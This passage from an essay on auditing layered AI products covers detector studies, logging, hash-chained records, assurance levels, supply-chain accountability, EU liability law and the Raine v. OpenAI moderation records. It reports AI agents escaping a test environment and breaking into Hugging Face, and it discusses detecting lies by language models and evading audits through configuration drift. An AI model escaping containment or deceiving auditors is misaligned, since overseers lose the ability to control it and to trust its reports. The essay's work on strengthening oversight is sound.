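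White-box access to the model isn't enough either. An auditor with the weights could find out whether the pharmacy's model can produce the right dose, but would learn nothing about the dosage table or the filter. For working out which part of the system caused an answer, the source code and deployment details may matter more than the weights.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access, data and compute can replace one another. They trained small detector programs for three auditing tasks, varying each detector's size, the number of queries it received and how much of the audited model it could access.

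One task resembles the detection of a hidden layer that rewrites a user's request. A dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by the chance that they would rank a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Detectors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no decision stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had. On average, seeing the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the model's last hidden layer another 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05. (A hidden layer here is a stage of computation inside the model, not a part of a product.)

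The results were different when the auditor measured the gap in how a model treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest detectors, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs. The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. Detectors with 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the model scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Detectors with full access and all the data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds.

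The first two tasks used tiny models with five input features, so the numbers won't apply to chatbots. The study also didn't vary access to logs or documents, though Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could do so with the same method. Still, it supports choosing the type of access to fit the question, and it shows that more queries can't always make up for a company's refusal to give access to the system's internals.

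### Evidence that would settle the question

A log of what each layer did is the most direct evidence about a past reply. For each request, it would record the prompt version, any inserted text, each classifier's score and threshold, the model that answered, and the text before and after every filter. In the pharmacy case, comparing the model's draft with the final reply would show whether the filter had deleted a warning. Keeping such logs creates a privacy risk because they also contain people's medical questions, and some business customers insist that providers keep nothing. Even a complete log can't show whether the model would have refused a request that a filter blocked.

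To find out which layer caused an answer, an auditor can run the same requests with and without the dosage table, then with and without the filter, and compare the results. The auditor can't remove the model's weights, so they have to substitute another model, and the conclusion may depend on which model they choose.

The number of tests can grow quickly with the number of layers. Three layers that can each be on or off have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in excessive doses from 12% to 6%, an auditor needs about 350 attempts with each combination, or about 2,800 for three layers and 360,000 for ten. Changing one layer at a time requires only 11 versions of a ten-layer product, but it misses cases in which either of two layers alone would have produced the mistake.

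Versions without safeguards can also be dangerous. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure rooms at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that a secure test environment should prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests, so that it can't prepare for them.

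These experiments reveal the cause of an old reply only if the auditor can rebuild the product as it was when it gave that reply. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make an audit out of date. A company may relax a filter's threshold, swap a classifier or route some users differently at certain times of day without changing the model's weights. An auditor therefore needs dated copies of prompts, classifiers, routing rules and serving code. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, for example, outsiders could read its published prompt but not the code that xAI blamed and later removed. Prompts are easy to store, but old serving software is harder to keep working.

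*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) warns that publishing everything would also create a risk, because attackers could use a safety prompt to design requests that get around it. The paper suggests selective disclosure, which could mean giving the full record to an auditor and a summary to the public.

Cryptography can make such records harder to falsify. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. A company can link its log entries by computing

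hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

where hₜ is the code after entry t. If the company gives an auditor today's code and later alters an old entry, the codes will no longer match. The method doesn't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it. Hardware attestation helps with that problem, because a chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded. It could confirm that a particular filter was running when the parent asked about the dose, but not that the filter changed the reply.

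Checks of this kind are not ready for the largest AI systems. Brundage and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia chips to keep each side's material private. The test involved only small systems that weren't in public use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the strongest checks might be ready in late 2027 if companies and governments invest heavily.

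Staff testimony and internal messages are the best evidence of intent. An engineer can explain why the company chose a threshold, who approved it and whether anyone had warned about the consequences. But people forget, and they may fear for their jobs. They may also not know the technical cause. When Claude Code got worse in March 2026, Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find out why. Testimony is therefore most useful when investigators can check it against records.

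### What audits could include

Brundage and colleagues combine most of these kinds of evidence in a scale of four assurance levels. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access that helps identify a layer | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Safety classifiers switched on and off | Most of the company's statements are true |
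| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | All safeguards removed and examined, sample logs, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety | The monitoring works as intended |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

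They recommend level 1 for leading AI companies in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Even level 1 would let an auditor test directly whether a classifier caused a block. Level 2 adds a check that the model under audit is the one customers use. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

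Auditors had limited access after a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The three could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigator who can't query the model can't rerun an event with one part changed, which is the test most likely to identify a cause.

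The incident didn't trigger a mandatory report either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would set audit requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models.

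Companies have also begun to host evaluators inside their offices. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. It would be sensible for outside auditors to find suspicious behaviour and for embedded evaluators to trace it to the model, the prompt or a safety classifier, provided that the evaluators can publish what they find.

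### Specifications for whole systems

Some disputes about which layer caused an answer arise because companies make promises about the model but not the whole product. Claude's constitution, for example, didn't prevent Fable 5's silent safeguard. A company in that position could say that its model had followed its specification even though a user had received a deliberately weakened answer.

Forethought suggests that companies either apply their existing model specifications to every deployment or write a separate "system spec" for the product as a whole. Either way, a user who showed that the product had broken a promise wouldn't have to work out whether the prompt, the weights or a classifier was responsible. That would remove the company's easiest excuse for breaking a promise such as "the product will say when it is withholding help".

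Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. Companies would have to prominently announce the interventions they do use, not mention them in an obscure section of a long document. An employee who discovered a secret intervention could then point to a broken public promise when reporting it. Forethought concedes that such pledges offer only weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

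A system specification would need to be precise to be useful. An auditor with access to the logs could check the claim that "no classifier adds instructions without a notice", but a claim as vague as "our product is honest" would leave room for argument about almost every reply.

### When different companies supply the layers

When several companies supply the parts of an AI system, perhaps none of them can see the whole chain, as a single company could from its own records. Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis. The passing remark leads to a formal report to the employer, even though each part may have worked as its supplier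 intended.

Auditors who tested only the language model would find a suitable reply to a crisis, while those who tested the finished chatbot would find an overreaction they might not be able to explain. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how information changes at each handover between parts and to test parts in combination. The companies involved would need to agree beforehand to keep compatible records, since the database owner's log is of little use if nobody can match it to the outside service's decision.

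Neumann and Singh draw on the idea of an "accountability horizon", which Cobbe, Veale and Singh described in 2023 as the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant can't see. The pharmacy may know only the company that built its chatbot. That company may know its model supplier but not what text the supplier inserts, and the model supplier may not know that a filter edits its output. Each can truthfully say that its own part appeared to work.

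The law can help an injured person by changing who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the starting assumption of a statistical test. A company gains nothing by releasing more data if the auditor assumes that its product complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but it has a reason to open its records if the auditor assumes that the product doesn't comply.

Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to make mistakes in at most 5% of answers, and an auditor finds three in 100. If the auditor has to prove a violation, the product passes, because three mistakes in 100 are no evidence of one. If the company has to prove compliance, it hasn't yet done so, because a product with a true error rate of 5% would make three or fewer mistakes in 100 answers about 26% of the time. If the company released 400 answers with 12 mistakes, the same 3% error rate would be enough to clear the product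 at the usual 5% significance level.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes part of the way towards the second approach. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The parent in the pharmacy example could claim against the chatbot's manufacturer by proving a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, without identifying which layer was at fault. To claim against the model maker or filter vendor, the parent would also have to show that the company's component was defective and made the whole product defective. The filter vendor could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the chatbot's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. If several companies are liable, the parent can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle their shares.

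A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules help an injured person who can't identify which layer of the system caused the harm, but the companies responsible will still need logs and contracts to divide the damages among themselves.

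The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A biologist who lost a week's work because a classifier wrongly blocked a request would probably have to rely on a contract or other law.

The EU's AI Act regulates record-keeping more directly. The text adopted in 2024, which the EU amended in 2026, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Their providers must agree in writing with most component suppliers on the information and technical access they need. A provider must report a serious incident once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm, even if it hasn't yet identified which layer was responsible. Until it has told the authorities, it also must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. That last rule would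 be valuable for any product whose prompts and filters can change overnight, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically classed as high-risk.

### The moderation records in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. The lawsuit shows what a company's internal records can add to a transcript, though both sides' statements are claims, not court findings.

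According to the lawsuit as Tech Policy Press describes it, OpenAI's systems monitored Raine's conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Fortune (2025) also reported the 377 flagged messages and the claim that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times.

Anyone with the transcript could count the 213 mentions, but the scores had to come from a classifier. The transcript would look the same if no classifier had checked the messages, if one had found little risk, or if one had found a high risk and the product had taken no action. The weakness is in detection in the first two cases, while in the third it is in the rule that connects a score to a response, or the lack of one. If the reported figures are accurate and the scores were available at the time, they point to the third explanation for at least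 some of the messages.

The figures don't show what OpenAI's rule was. A threshold of 50% would have selected 181 messages and one of 90% only 23, so an investigator would need to know the rule. They would also need the time of each score, the version of the classifier, and a record of anything the product did in response, such as adding a reminder to the model's input without blocking anything.

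The same records could help explain the replies that OpenAI cites in its defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Those suggestions could have come from the model's training, its instructions or text that a classifier triggered. Someone trying to prevent another death would need to know which, and why the suggestions appeared in some replies but not others.

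Raine's parents also blame changes in how OpenAI told ChatGPT to respond. They allege that in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they say their son's use rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

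That timing is compatible with their account, but a worsening crisis could also have increased his use regardless of what OpenAI changed. A company can apply a new written policy to a chatbot through further training or the system prompt, which take different amounts of time, or not apply it at all. Dated copies of the prompts and model versions would show what was in place during each conversation. Running the old versions on the same messages could then show how much the change affected the replies, but not how different replies would have affected him.

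OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and says Raine had described having suicidal thoughts several years before he used it. The company also argues that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, according to PC Gamer. This defence concerns the product as a whole, so if a court accepted it, the outcome would no longer depend on whether the model, the prompt or a safety classifier caused the answers.

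If a court rejected it, the parents wouldn't need to divide responsibility between a model maker and a product developer, because OpenAI is both. The moderation records would still bear on their negligence claims, which depend partly on what the company knew or should have known. A high score shows that software detected a risk. The court would need internal messages and testimony from the system's designers to establish whether anyone at OpenAI saw such scores or had considered what the product should do about them.
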